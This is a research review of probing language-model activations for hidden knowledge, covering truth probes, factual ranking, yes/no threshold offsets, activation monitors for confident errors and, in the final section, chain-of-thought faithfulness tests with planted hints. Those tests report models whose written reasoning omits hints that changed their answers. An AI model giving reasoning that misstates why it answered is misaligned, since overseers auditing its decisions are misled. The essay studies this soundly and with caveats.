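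The label-free method did no better on these sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann trained its probes on simple statements paired with their negations, and the probes reached a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. In one layer the average score was 0.99 for plain sentences and 0.01 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect negation. Burns and colleagues rescale the activations to prevent this, but the rescaling didn't work here. The original study mostly used longer and more structured statements, so this isn't quite a failed replication.

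There is also a general reason to expect trouble. Take any property P that a sentence might have, such as being commonly believed. Then

Pr(x is true and P) + Pr(x is false or not P) = 1

so a probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" satisfies the adding-up condition as well as one that tracks truth. Labels don't remove the problem, because the sentences that researchers can label with certainty tend to be commonly believed.

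Even an accurate probe may not measure the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are very good and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't what he believes.

Later work makes a universal truth detector look unlikely, though a probe can still work well on one kind of question. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks mostly learn nearly perpendicular directions and fail on one another's tasks. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes got much worse once a task needed a few steps of computation. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested statements increasingly unlike the model's training text and concluded that truth probes rely on superficial resemblance to that text.

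Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, suggest that probes instead pick up whether the model is recalling something about the subject, because that is mainly what activations reflect. If a model wrongly gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, it draws on the same strong association that lets it answer, correctly, that he studied there. If it gives a birthplace for someone who doesn't appear in its training data, it has no association to draw on.

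To separate these cases, they blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the position where the model writes its answer. They called an error "associated" if this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for right answers. Of the 8,787 errors LLaMA-3-8B made, 1,406 were associated. Existing detection methods separated the other errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but for associated errors the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69. Associated errors made up 14% of the answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular, so ordinary users probably see them often.

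### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues ask a narrower question than whether a probe can detect truth. Given one question and many candidate answers, does some score put the right answers above the wrong ones? For a question q and a score S, they define

K = (number of pairs with S(q, right) > S(q, wrong)) / (number of pairs)

where each pair consists of one right answer and one plausible wrong one. A second measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. The full definition also averages K over different phrasings of the question, but the experiment used only one phrasing.

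K resembles AUROC, except that the comparison stays within a single question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't affect it.

A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score, which may use activations, gets a higher average K than every observable score, which may use only token probabilities. The difference must also be statistically significant.

The researchers tested the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. These facts have one clear answer and are hard to guess, unlike capital cities, of which there are only about 200.

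For each question, the study collected the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token, plus 1,000 sampled answers. In 64% of questions the reference answer was missing from the samples, so it was added by hand. A larger model from another family, Qwen2.5 14B, marked each candidate right or wrong, and a human check found it more than 99% accurate. The study dropped the 8% or so of questions where every sample was right, because these had no wrong answer to compare.

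The internal score was a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, the researchers paired the model's right answer with a wrong one, which they got by sampling with more randomness until one appeared. They used questions the model knew so that the probe would learn to compare answers. A probe trained on whatever the model says could instead learn to recognise unfamiliar questions.

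The three observable scores were the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, and the length adjustment takes its n-th root for an answer of n tokens.

### The bus question in full

For example, the question about the Volvo B58 has six candidate answers. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are correct and the other four are wrong, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer.

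| Candidate | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

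By plain probability, the correct answer "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", while "Volvo Buses", also correct, ranks above none of them. That gives three pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. Adjusting for length favours longer answers, which moves "BMW Group" above "Volvo" and leaves only two such pairs.

P(True) does much better, ranking five of the eight pairs correctly. It scores "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", and "Volvo" above the last two. "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group" at 0.980, but this definition doesn't count ties. AUROC would count the tie as half, giving 5.5 out of 8.

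The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, though some only narrowly: it scores "Volvo" at 0.080 and "BMW Group" at 0.065. Even the best answer scores below 0.5, so using the probe to accept or reject answers with a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected all six. "BMW" is probably an associated error of the kind Cheang and colleagues found hard to detect, since Gemma seems to link B58 with BMW's engine, but the probe scored it very low. This is one hand-picked example, and the averages matter more.

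### How large the gap is

P(True) was always the best observable score, and the probe beat it for all three models on all four kinds of question. The probe's K was 40% higher than P(True)'s on average, 57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama.

These gaps are relative, so 40% doesn't mean that 40% of a model's facts are hidden. A rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, would be a gap of 40%. Llama's gap was small because its P(True) was good, so an observer with token probabilities could already detect most of what the probe detected. The gap varies too much between models to treat 40% as a constant of language models.

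On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the right answer to the candidates for these questions, and the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions. This is unlikely to be luck. On the questions about spouses, the models gave more than 200 different wrong answers per question on average, so a probe that ranked at random would seldom have put the right name first.

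Later, the paper gives the figure as 7.2%. This count explicitly requires that none of the 1,000 samples was right, that the reference answer had a probability below 0.01, and that the probe ranked every pair correctly. The 9% figure is stated without the probability condition, so the 7.2% count is nominally stricter.

But that condition should exclude almost nothing. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, of being absent from 1,000 samples. The difference more likely comes from how the answers are worded. The exact reference answer was missing for 64% of questions, but every sample was wrong for only 56%, so for the other 8% the model gave a right answer in different words. For the bus question, for example, "Volvo" appeared but "Volvo Buses" didn't. If the 9% includes such questions, it would be larger. Gekhman and colleagues don't reconcile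 the two figures, so this explanation is a guess, and 7.2% is the safer figure to use.

The probe improved accuracy only modestly. Taking the most probable token each time gave the right answer to 21.2% of the questions, and letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. A perfect judge of the same samples would have scored 44.3%, so the probe missed many right answers. Adding the right answer to the samples raised the probe's score to 32.0%, so much of its potential gain depended on being given the answer.

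### A trained probe against untrained scores

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the observable scores used no labels. An observer with token probabilities could use the same labels, for example by putting some of them in the prompt, as Kadavath and colleagues did to improve P(True). Villuri and colleagues found that much apparent hidden knowledge in yes-or-no tests comes from a misplaced threshold, and that probes beat matched baselines by only 0.008 to 0.076 in AUROC. A misplaced threshold can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because K depends only on the order of the scores. But the gap they found might also shrink if the observable scores used the labels.

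Training also lets a probe learn clues that have nothing to do with the model's memory. For example, the answer "Volvo Buses" shares a word with its question, and married people often share a surname. The researchers removed questions that contained the full reference answer, but partial overlaps like "Volvo" remain. Training the same probe on a different system can test for these clues. Azaria and Mitchell did this with BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and got 54% accuracy, which suggests that the wording of their sentences provided few clues. The same control on the spouse and manufacturer questions would show how much of the probe's score comes from such clues.

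The right answer in the probe's training data was always the model's own first choice, so the probe could have learned to score answers by how much probability the model gives them. The answers the model never sampled are good evidence against this, because the probe ranked them first even though the model gave them almost no probability.

### Every observable score

The definition requires the probe to beat all observable scores, but the researchers tested only three. They also tried asking for stated confidence on several scales, but dropped it after poor early results. They didn't, for instance, add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer, or combine the three scores into one. The best of three scores can't be better than the best of all possible scores, so testing only three can make the gap look larger. But they also used a single simple probe, and a better method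 of reading the activations might have found more, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The experiment doesn't show which error is bigger.

Taken literally, the test for hidden knowledge is impossible to pass. Someone with all the token probabilities and the output matrix can recover the model's last state, and so in principle the whole prompt, including the proposed answer. Anything a probe computes from the activations is therefore also a function of the outputs, though it may be a complicated one. So "hidden" can only mean hard to read from the outputs with the methods people actually use, which is still an important property.

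### Recognising an answer and recalling it

Picking the right name from a list is easier than producing it. People often can't think of a word but recognise it when they hear it, and Gekhman and colleagues compare their result to this tip-of-the-tongue state. If knowing a fact means being reliably disposed to answer correctly, a model that never gives the right answer in 1,000 attempts doesn't know the fact, but under the ranking definition it can know it perfectly.

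Some of this recognition is visible from outside, since P(True) beat the answer's own probability in every test. Models were better at judging a proposed answer than at producing it. An observer with token probabilities could use this without a probe, but only if someone first proposes the answer.

The models in this study had at most 9 billion parameters, because sampling and grading so many answers is expensive. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) studied much larger models using only their text output. In the title, "empty shelves" means the model never stored a fact, and "lost keys" means it stored the fact but can't retrieve it. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

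To test whether a model had stored a fact, such as that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer, which didn't contain the answer itself. The model then either completed the sentence or answered a question. It counted as having stored the fact if it got more than half of its gradable attempts right on either task. It counted as knowing the fact only if it passed on all four ordinary questions without the text, two in the original direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two in reverse (who first played at the Boardwalk?).

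GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but couldn't recall a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts a model hadn't stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share it had stored but couldn't recall grew to as much as 40%.

The scoring rule exaggerates the gap between stored and retrieved facts because a model has to pass only one of the two storage tasks but all four ordinary questions. If a model had a 92% chance of passing any question, independently of the others, it would pass at least one storage task 99% of the time and all four ordinary questions only 72% of the time. The true effect is smaller because real questions about the same fact aren't independent. A gap also remains under an easier test, since GPT-5 retrieved only 83% of its stored facts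 on the questions asked in the original direction.

The multiple-choice versions are better evidence that models can recognise facts they fail to recall. Without answer options, GPT-5 got 74% on reversed questions, nine points below its score in the original direction, and nearly all the models showed a similar drop. With four options to choose from, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. The models seem to encode the link between the Boardwalk and Oasis in both directions, but they can't always recall the name when given the club.

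How often a fact comes up also affects retrieval more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It could retrieve 84.6% of the stored facts from the first group and 63.3% from the second.

An observer who reads only text can recover some of these facts by letting the model reason before it answers. In models built to reason, this recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't retrieve directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Reasoning therefore probably helps models find facts they already have, since storage should matter less if they were just working out or guessing the answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still failed on 11% to 12% of the facts.

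Calderon and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Inside-Out*, suggest that a model may be able to retrieve seemingly hidden knowledge, but only in the right context. A better prompt might then produce an answer that didn't appear in 1,000 responses to the original question. This is plausible, but the two studies used different models and questions, and Calderon and colleagues didn't look at activations. Their study therefore doesn't show how many of the never-sampled answers in *Inside-Out* a better prompt would produce.

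## A model that answers yes to every question

When a probe is more accurate than a model's answers, the information the probe reads must be lost somewhere between the activations and the final word. Villuri and colleagues traced where this happens in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave it 1,200 prompts, each of which listed some premises, stated a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, with YES and NO as the only permitted answers. Half of the conclusions followed, but the model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time.

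Each false conclusion differed from a true one by a single edit. Of the 600 edits, 527 reversed a statement, usually by adding or removing a "not", and the other 73 swapped the things being described. In one true conclusion, for example, an application builds successfully and a module counts as tested. In the false version, the module builds successfully and the application counts as tested. The researchers also used fixed rules to make 503 false conclusions, and the model answered YES to those too.

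A linear probe on the activations at layer 18 separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. It would be mostly wrong to conclude from the answers alone that the model can't do logic, or from the probe result alone that it knows the answers and hides them.

### The margin

The gap between the YES score and the NO score, whose sign decides the answer, is called the margin:

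m = ℓ_YES − ℓ_NO = (w_YES − w_NO) · h

Here h is the last state and each w is the row of the output matrix for that word. By the softmax formula, m also equals log(P(YES)/P(NO)), so an observer who has those two token probabilities can compute m without reading the activations or training anything.

The margin had an AUROC of 0.887, so most of the evidence had reached the model's output scores. The answers didn't show it because the model switches from YES to NO at a margin of zero, and every margin was positive. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

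Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 3.9 and 3.2 and two invalid ones have margins of 2.7 and 2.1. Both valid conclusions rank above both invalid ones, but the model answers YES to all four. If an observer counts only margins above 2.93 as a yes, all four verdicts are right.

Villuri and colleagues obtained the average cut-off of 2.93 by fitting a cut-off on 29 of the 30 logical patterns in the test, applying it to the remaining pattern, and repeating this for each pattern in turn. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. A margin of 2.93 means that YES is about 19 times as probable as NO, so the corrected rule accepts a YES only when it has at least about 95% of the probability that the two words share. An observer without labels who knew that half of the conclusions were valid could put the cut-off at the median margin, which also gave 81.0%.

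The cut-off doesn't carry over well to other prompts. When the researchers applied it to a differently worded prompt, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two prompts had similar offsets and 63% to 75% if the offsets were two standard deviations apart. They also tried measuring the model's lean towards YES on meaningless placeholder text and correcting for it, but accuracy was only 55.9%.

The corrected accuracy is close to the best that any cut-off could achieve. If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions follow two bell curves of equal width, the highest possible accuracy is

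Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 80% for the margin and 90% for the probe, and the measured figures were 81.0% and 89.8%. So the misplaced threshold accounts for 31 of the 40 percentage points between the model's answers and the probe, and the other nine come from information that the margin lacks.

### Why worked examples help

Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.9%, almost exactly what the fitted number achieved. The examples mostly moved the threshold rather than teaching the model logic. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, so about half of the margins were now negative. The examples also reordered the trials somewhat (the rank correlation between the margins before and after was 0.79), but the new order was hardly better than the old one, as the AUROC of the margin rose only from 0.880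 to 0.893.

Letting the model write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy more, to 90.2%. No cut-off on the original margin could reach that accuracy, so the reasoning probably added new computation.

The version of Qwen3-0.6B without post-training also answered YES nearly every time, with an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, so training the model to please people can't explain the lean towards YES. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards yes and others towards no, and it cites a study of 37,975 question variations in which models leaned towards "No" in English. People who answer surveys tend to lean towards yes, by around 10% according to an estimate that *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes.

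A single yes-or-no answer is therefore hard to interpret. According to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one token reflects the model's verdict, its preference for the word "yes" and its preference for whichever option came first. A model may say yes when asked if it approves of an action and yes again when asked if it opposes it. Asking both ways is a simple check that needs only the model's text output. Villuri and colleagues tried something similar by negating their question, and the model still mostly answered YES.

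Comparing the probabilities a model gives to two sentences often avoids the problem. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested grammar in 101 languages with pairs of sentences, one of them ungrammatical. When asked which sentence was correct, the assistant version of Llama 3 8B got 57% right, but it gave the correct sentence a higher probability 79% of the time. Gemma 4 31B, also an assistant, did better when asked, scoring 82% compared with 76% by probability.

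### Three explanations for a useless answer

Villuri and colleagues propose measuring both the margin and a probe whenever a model's answers are no better than chance.

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | Predicted remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | Ranks well | Ranks well | One fitted number, or worked examples |
| Concealed verdict | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to activations |
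| No verdict | Near chance | Near chance | None |

Qwen3-0.6B's problem on the logic task is mainly a misplaced threshold, though a small part of its verdict is concealed. The scheme is useful, but the predicted remedy for a concealed verdict is too pessimistic. The margin uses only the yes and no token scores, and an observer may have access to others. In the picture experiment by Fedzechkina and colleagues, an object's colour could be read from 30 to 40 token scores but not from the yes and no scores alone. A different prompt or some written reasoning might also reveal a concealed verdict.

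The table omits a test in which the researchers told models to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" otherwise. With one ordering of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but with the letters swapped. Moving the threshold can't fix this, though an auditor with a few labelled examples could reverse the scores.

To check that their method doesn't find hidden verdicts everywhere, Villuri and colleagues built a second task. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model judges a claim about where the ant ends up. Each false position is the true endpoint of some other path, so nobody can spot a false claim without following the moves. A probe given only the claimed position scored exactly 0.500.

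The model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little signal for either to detect. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

The short-path results fit poorly with the paper's main message that most so-called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. The margin captured more than four-fifths of the probe's advantage over chance in the logic task, but less than half on the short paths. The short paths are also the cleaner test, because their claims contain no clues of their own. A misplaced threshold may therefore explain most of the gap only when the model does the task fairly well.

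Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, favour the view that a model's answers can conceal what it knows. They trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose, and found that the two relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the later layers. For Qwen2.5 7B, the probe for the right option beat the model's answers by 21 points on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, but was within 0.3 points of the model on four of five tests of ordinary knowledge.

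Some of these gaps still look like offsets. Park and colleagues also used questions about social stereotypes where "undetermined" is the right answer about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B chose it in only 13% to 27% of cases, and adding a constant to that option's score might correct many of the errors. The TruthfulQA gap is harder to explain this way, although a probe could have learned what true answers to trick questions tend to sound like.

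### Larger models

| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's own answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

In the larger models, the offset on the logic task disappears and the probe adds only about 0.01 to the AUROC. The 8B model's answers are worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. An observer could have used the margin to get a verdict for all of them.

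Villuri and colleagues call the remaining gap thin but real. The 4B model's margin puts 2.1% of pairs in the wrong order and the probe 1.1%, a difference of only one percentage point, but one that removes about half of the mistakes. On the 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged, a probe trained on other logical patterns gave the right verdict 63% of the time. This is a substantial gain for someone who wants to catch a good model's rare errors.

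### Controls that a claim of hidden knowledge needs

A high probe score shows that something in the activations correlates with the right answer, but it may be something that anyone could see by reading the text.

In a separate experiment, Villuri and colleagues had the models write conclusions instead of judging them, then trained probes to predict which were correct. Under strict grading, the probe for the 4B model had an AUROC of 0.818, while a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, reached 0.947. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which a reader can see.

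A one-word answer removes such clues, but the conclusion being judged can contain its own. When the researchers deleted the premises, which should make the task impossible, the probe still scored 0.817 on the logic problems. It scored 0.933 on negated conclusions, probably because a negated sentence often sounds odd. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had a similar problem because they had learned to detect negation. Since most of the false conclusions were reversed statements, the 0.964 score overstates how much logic the model had done. The strongest evidence that it had done some is that, on conclusions in which two things swapped roles, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

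Clues can also come from the question. If a test mixes easy old facts with events after the model's training data ends, a probe can do well by noticing a recent year. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) added obscure older facts to a set of 784 questions to break this link, and compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that saw only information about the question. On that set, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat this baseline by about three points or less at predicting right answers. On two standard trivia sets, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat it by 21 to 25 points, two to six times Qwen's lead on the same sets. The control doesn't always remove the signal, so the only way to know its effect is to run it.

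A tougher version of this control uses misleading wording. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes to predict what a request requires, such as looking something up or changing something in the world. One test question mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a live inventory check, but then gives the number it asks for. On 220 such questions, the probes beat the best text classifier by 20 to 24 points, which is good evidence that they use more than surface wording. The probes also beat the models' own written classifications, but this is less impressive because the probes had learned the researchers' definitions from 1,600 labelled examples, while the models got four.

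Labels can also create a signal. When Villuri and colleagues graded written conclusions by matching keywords, 15.7% counted as correct, but only 5.5% did when two stronger models judged the meaning. If the label depends on the wording, a probe can predict it from the wording.

The logic task avoids this, since a conclusion either follows or doesn't. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, went further and used algebra software to prove their labels. They wrote physics problems in four versions that differed in one irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer, 36 joules, to all four versions of that question, but the probability of that answer fell by a factor of 2.8 when the floor area changed from 10 to 80 square metres. The researchers trained a probe to predict which problems would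 show such a drop, and it had an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier trained on the same labels using only token entropy reached 0.727, and the difference was within statistical error.

Finally, the test material has to differ from the training material in more than topic. The logic problems came from 30 proof patterns, each written out in 20 subjects. With a random split, a probe could learn a pattern's conclusion from 19 subjects and recognise it in the twentieth. Villuri and colleagues therefore tested the probe only on patterns left out of training, and Mishra and colleagues left out whole families of problems.

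### What this means for hidden facts

The yes-or-no result barely weakens Gekhman and colleagues' finding that probes rank answers to factual questions better than token probabilities do, because their measure depends only on the order of the scores. A general lean towards "True" adds the same constant to every candidate's margin, so the order stays the same. Only a lean that differs between candidates, such as one that favours longer names, could change the order.

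An offset could still matter through rounding. When margins are large, P(True) is close to 1 for every candidate, and storing it with few digits may give different candidates the same value. In the Volvo bus example, the three highest values of P(True) were 0.980, 0.941 and 0.926. These equal 251/256, 241/256 and 237/256 to three decimals, and a common 16-bit number format can store only multiples of 1/256 between 0.5 and 1. If the researchers computed P(True) in that format, the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" may come from rounding. Their measure counts a tie as a failure, so rounding would make P(True) look worse and the hidden knowledge look larger. This is a guess from a single example, but it would be easy to check with the raw margins, which don't have this problem.

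The tasks also differ too much for one result to predict the other. In the logic task, the prompt contains everything the model needs, and models of 4B and larger do so well that a probe can add little. In the factual task, the model must recall something from training, and it usually fails. The short ant paths, which the small model could only partly follow, may be a better guide to half-known facts. The probe had a large lead on those paths.

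### Hazards that a model missed

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 53 percentage points between what Qwen2.5 7B knows and what it does. The model was given 400 patient messages, of which doctors had judged 144 to describe a hazard, such as a dangerous drug combination. It flagged 65 of the 144, or 45.1%. A probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless messages with an AUROC of 98.2%. The reported gap is the AUROC minus the percentage of hazards the model flagged.

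The subtraction is a mistake because the two numbers measure different things. The 45.1% is a detection rate, which depends on how readily the model raises an alarm, while an AUROC does not. A system with an AUROC of 98.2% could detect only 45% of hazards if its threshold were strict enough. A fair comparison uses the AUROC of the model's flags. For a yes-or-no signal, that is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless messages not flagged. The model didn't flag 84.4% of the harmless messages, so the AUROC of its flags is (0.451 + 0.844)/2, or about 0.65. The gap is then 0.33, which is still large.

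Part of it comes from how the researchers scored the model's replies. They searched for phrases such as "call your doctor", but the model often advised staff to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a better list of phrases, measured detection rose to 72.9%, so the model had detected 40 of the 79 hazards first counted as missed.

The probe's score has problems too. A doctor wrote 200 of the messages for the study, and 132 of those described hazards. The other 200 were real messages, and only 12 of those described hazards. A classifier that learned only to tell invented cases from real ones would have an AUROC of 0.83. Basu and colleagues don't report a baseline trained on the text alone or separate probe scores for each half. The probe already reached 0.96 at layer 0, where the network has done very little processing, which suggests that its score comes mostly from the vocabulary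 of the messages.

Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the model by altering its activations. The best method fixed 19 of the 79 misses and spoiled 4 of the 65 correct detections. They conclude that the model has knowledge it can't act on. But the probe may have been detecting mainly style and vocabulary, in which case there's no particular reason to expect that altering the activations would change the medical advice. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

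### Monitors for confident errors

An activation monitor would be most valuable where a model is both confident and wrong, because token probabilities give no warning there. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much a probe can add in such cases. The target was the model's loss at each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Carmichael computed the rank correlation between probe score and loss, then controlled for the model's top token probability. Across 14 models, this removed 60% of the raw correlation on average.

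The remaining signal was 0.263 for Qwen2.5 3B and 0.091 for Llama 3.2 3B. Anything below 0.15 is hard to tell from noise. In Pythia, a series of models trained in the same way on essentially the same data, the three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10, and the other six scored 0.21 to 0.38. One of those three had reached 0.314 early in training and then lost the signal, even as its predictions of text kept improving.

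This is reasonable evidence that the signal can be present in one model and absent in a similar one, but the paper's title is too strong. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, heads and activations per layer, yet they scored 0.313 and 0.093, so training matters as well, as Carmichael accepts. No other Pythia models had 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't show whether the number of layers, the number of heads or the combination matters.

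The control for confidence is also weaker than it could be, because the top probability is only one property of the output. When Carmichael added entropy to the controls, the remaining correlation for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.240 to 0.103, below the level he treats as undetectable elsewhere in the paper.

The practical claim is that the monitor catches about one in eight errors that a confidence check misses, when each of the two flags 20% of the answers. A monitor that flags answers at random would do about as well. Take the medical exam questions, where Qwen2.5 7B got 400 of 1,000 wrong:

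- If the confidence check were perfect, its 200 flags would all be errors, leaving 200. Random flagging would catch 20% of those, or 40, which is 10% of all errors.
- If the confidence check were useless, it would catch 80 errors and leave 320. Random flagging would catch 64 of those, or 16% of all errors.

The monitor caught 13.4%, in the middle of this range. Carmichael computed a random baseline only for ordinary text, where the smallest model's monitor caught 14.9% of errors and random flagging would have caught 13.0%. The comparison also doesn't account for the extra checking. Someone with time to check another 20% of the answers could check the next least confident ones instead.

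In the three models that Carmichael tested, the monitor had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.57 on confidently stated misconceptions, the errors that a reader is least likely to notice.

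## Reading a model's written reasoning

Writing out its steps raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the logic task from 50% to 90%. Developers use this effect in reasoning models, which they train, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. A reader then gets hundreds or thousands of tokens instead of one word. This text reveals more when the model couldn't have reached the answer without it, because the written steps are then part of how the model got there. If the model could have answered at once, the text may leave out whatever produced the answer.

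### Planted hints

Researchers can check for omissions by planting a cause and seeing whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts in 2023, for example by attributing one of the answers to an authority. The biases shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them. Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a larger test in 2025 for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a planted hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

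Young repeated the test on 12 open models, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. If the model switches to that option, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. In those cases only, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Five of the hints were pieces of text, and they changed 10,276 answers. Young graded the reasoning in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a looser classifier searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

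| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, looser classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got the answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
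| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

How often models acknowledge the professor hint depends heavily on the grading. Nearly every model that switched to the professor's option mentioned the professor, but Sonnet 4 classified only about half of the reasoning as relying on the professor's opinion. Suppose a model writes that an expert favours C, says it will check for itself, goes through the options and settles on C. It has mentioned the hint but given a misleading picture of why it chose C, so whether this counts as an acknowledgment is a judgement call.

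The models' faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure Chen, Benton and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A figure like "39% faithful" therefore depends on the hints and the grader as well as the model.

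### What silence about a hint proves

If a hint changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning leaves out part of what caused the answer. This matters to anyone who audits a decision by reading the model's reasons.

When a model's written reasoning omits a hint that influenced its answer, the omission doesn't show that the model concealed anything. The hint could raise the score of one option inside the network without leaving any trace that the model could later put into words. Similarly, a shopper who picks a jar because it is at eye level may sincerely say that they chose it for the price.

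Models may also have left some hints unmentioned because the hints did not influence them. Young counts every switch to the hinted option as an effect of the hint, although a model can switch for other reasons. A sixth hint only reordered the options so that the target came first, and models switched to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3%. If as many switches happened by chance under the "you chose this before" hint, that hint caused only about 464 of the 650 switches counted, and models acknowledged it in about half of those, not 35.5%. This correction is rough because the reordering may have had an effect of its own. The correction would change little for the hints that shifted thousands of answers.

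The panel of three models could also have missed acknowledgments near the end of long chains of thought. It read at most 4,000 characters of each chain, or roughly 1,000 tokens, while OLMo-3-7B's median chain was 3,818 tokens long.

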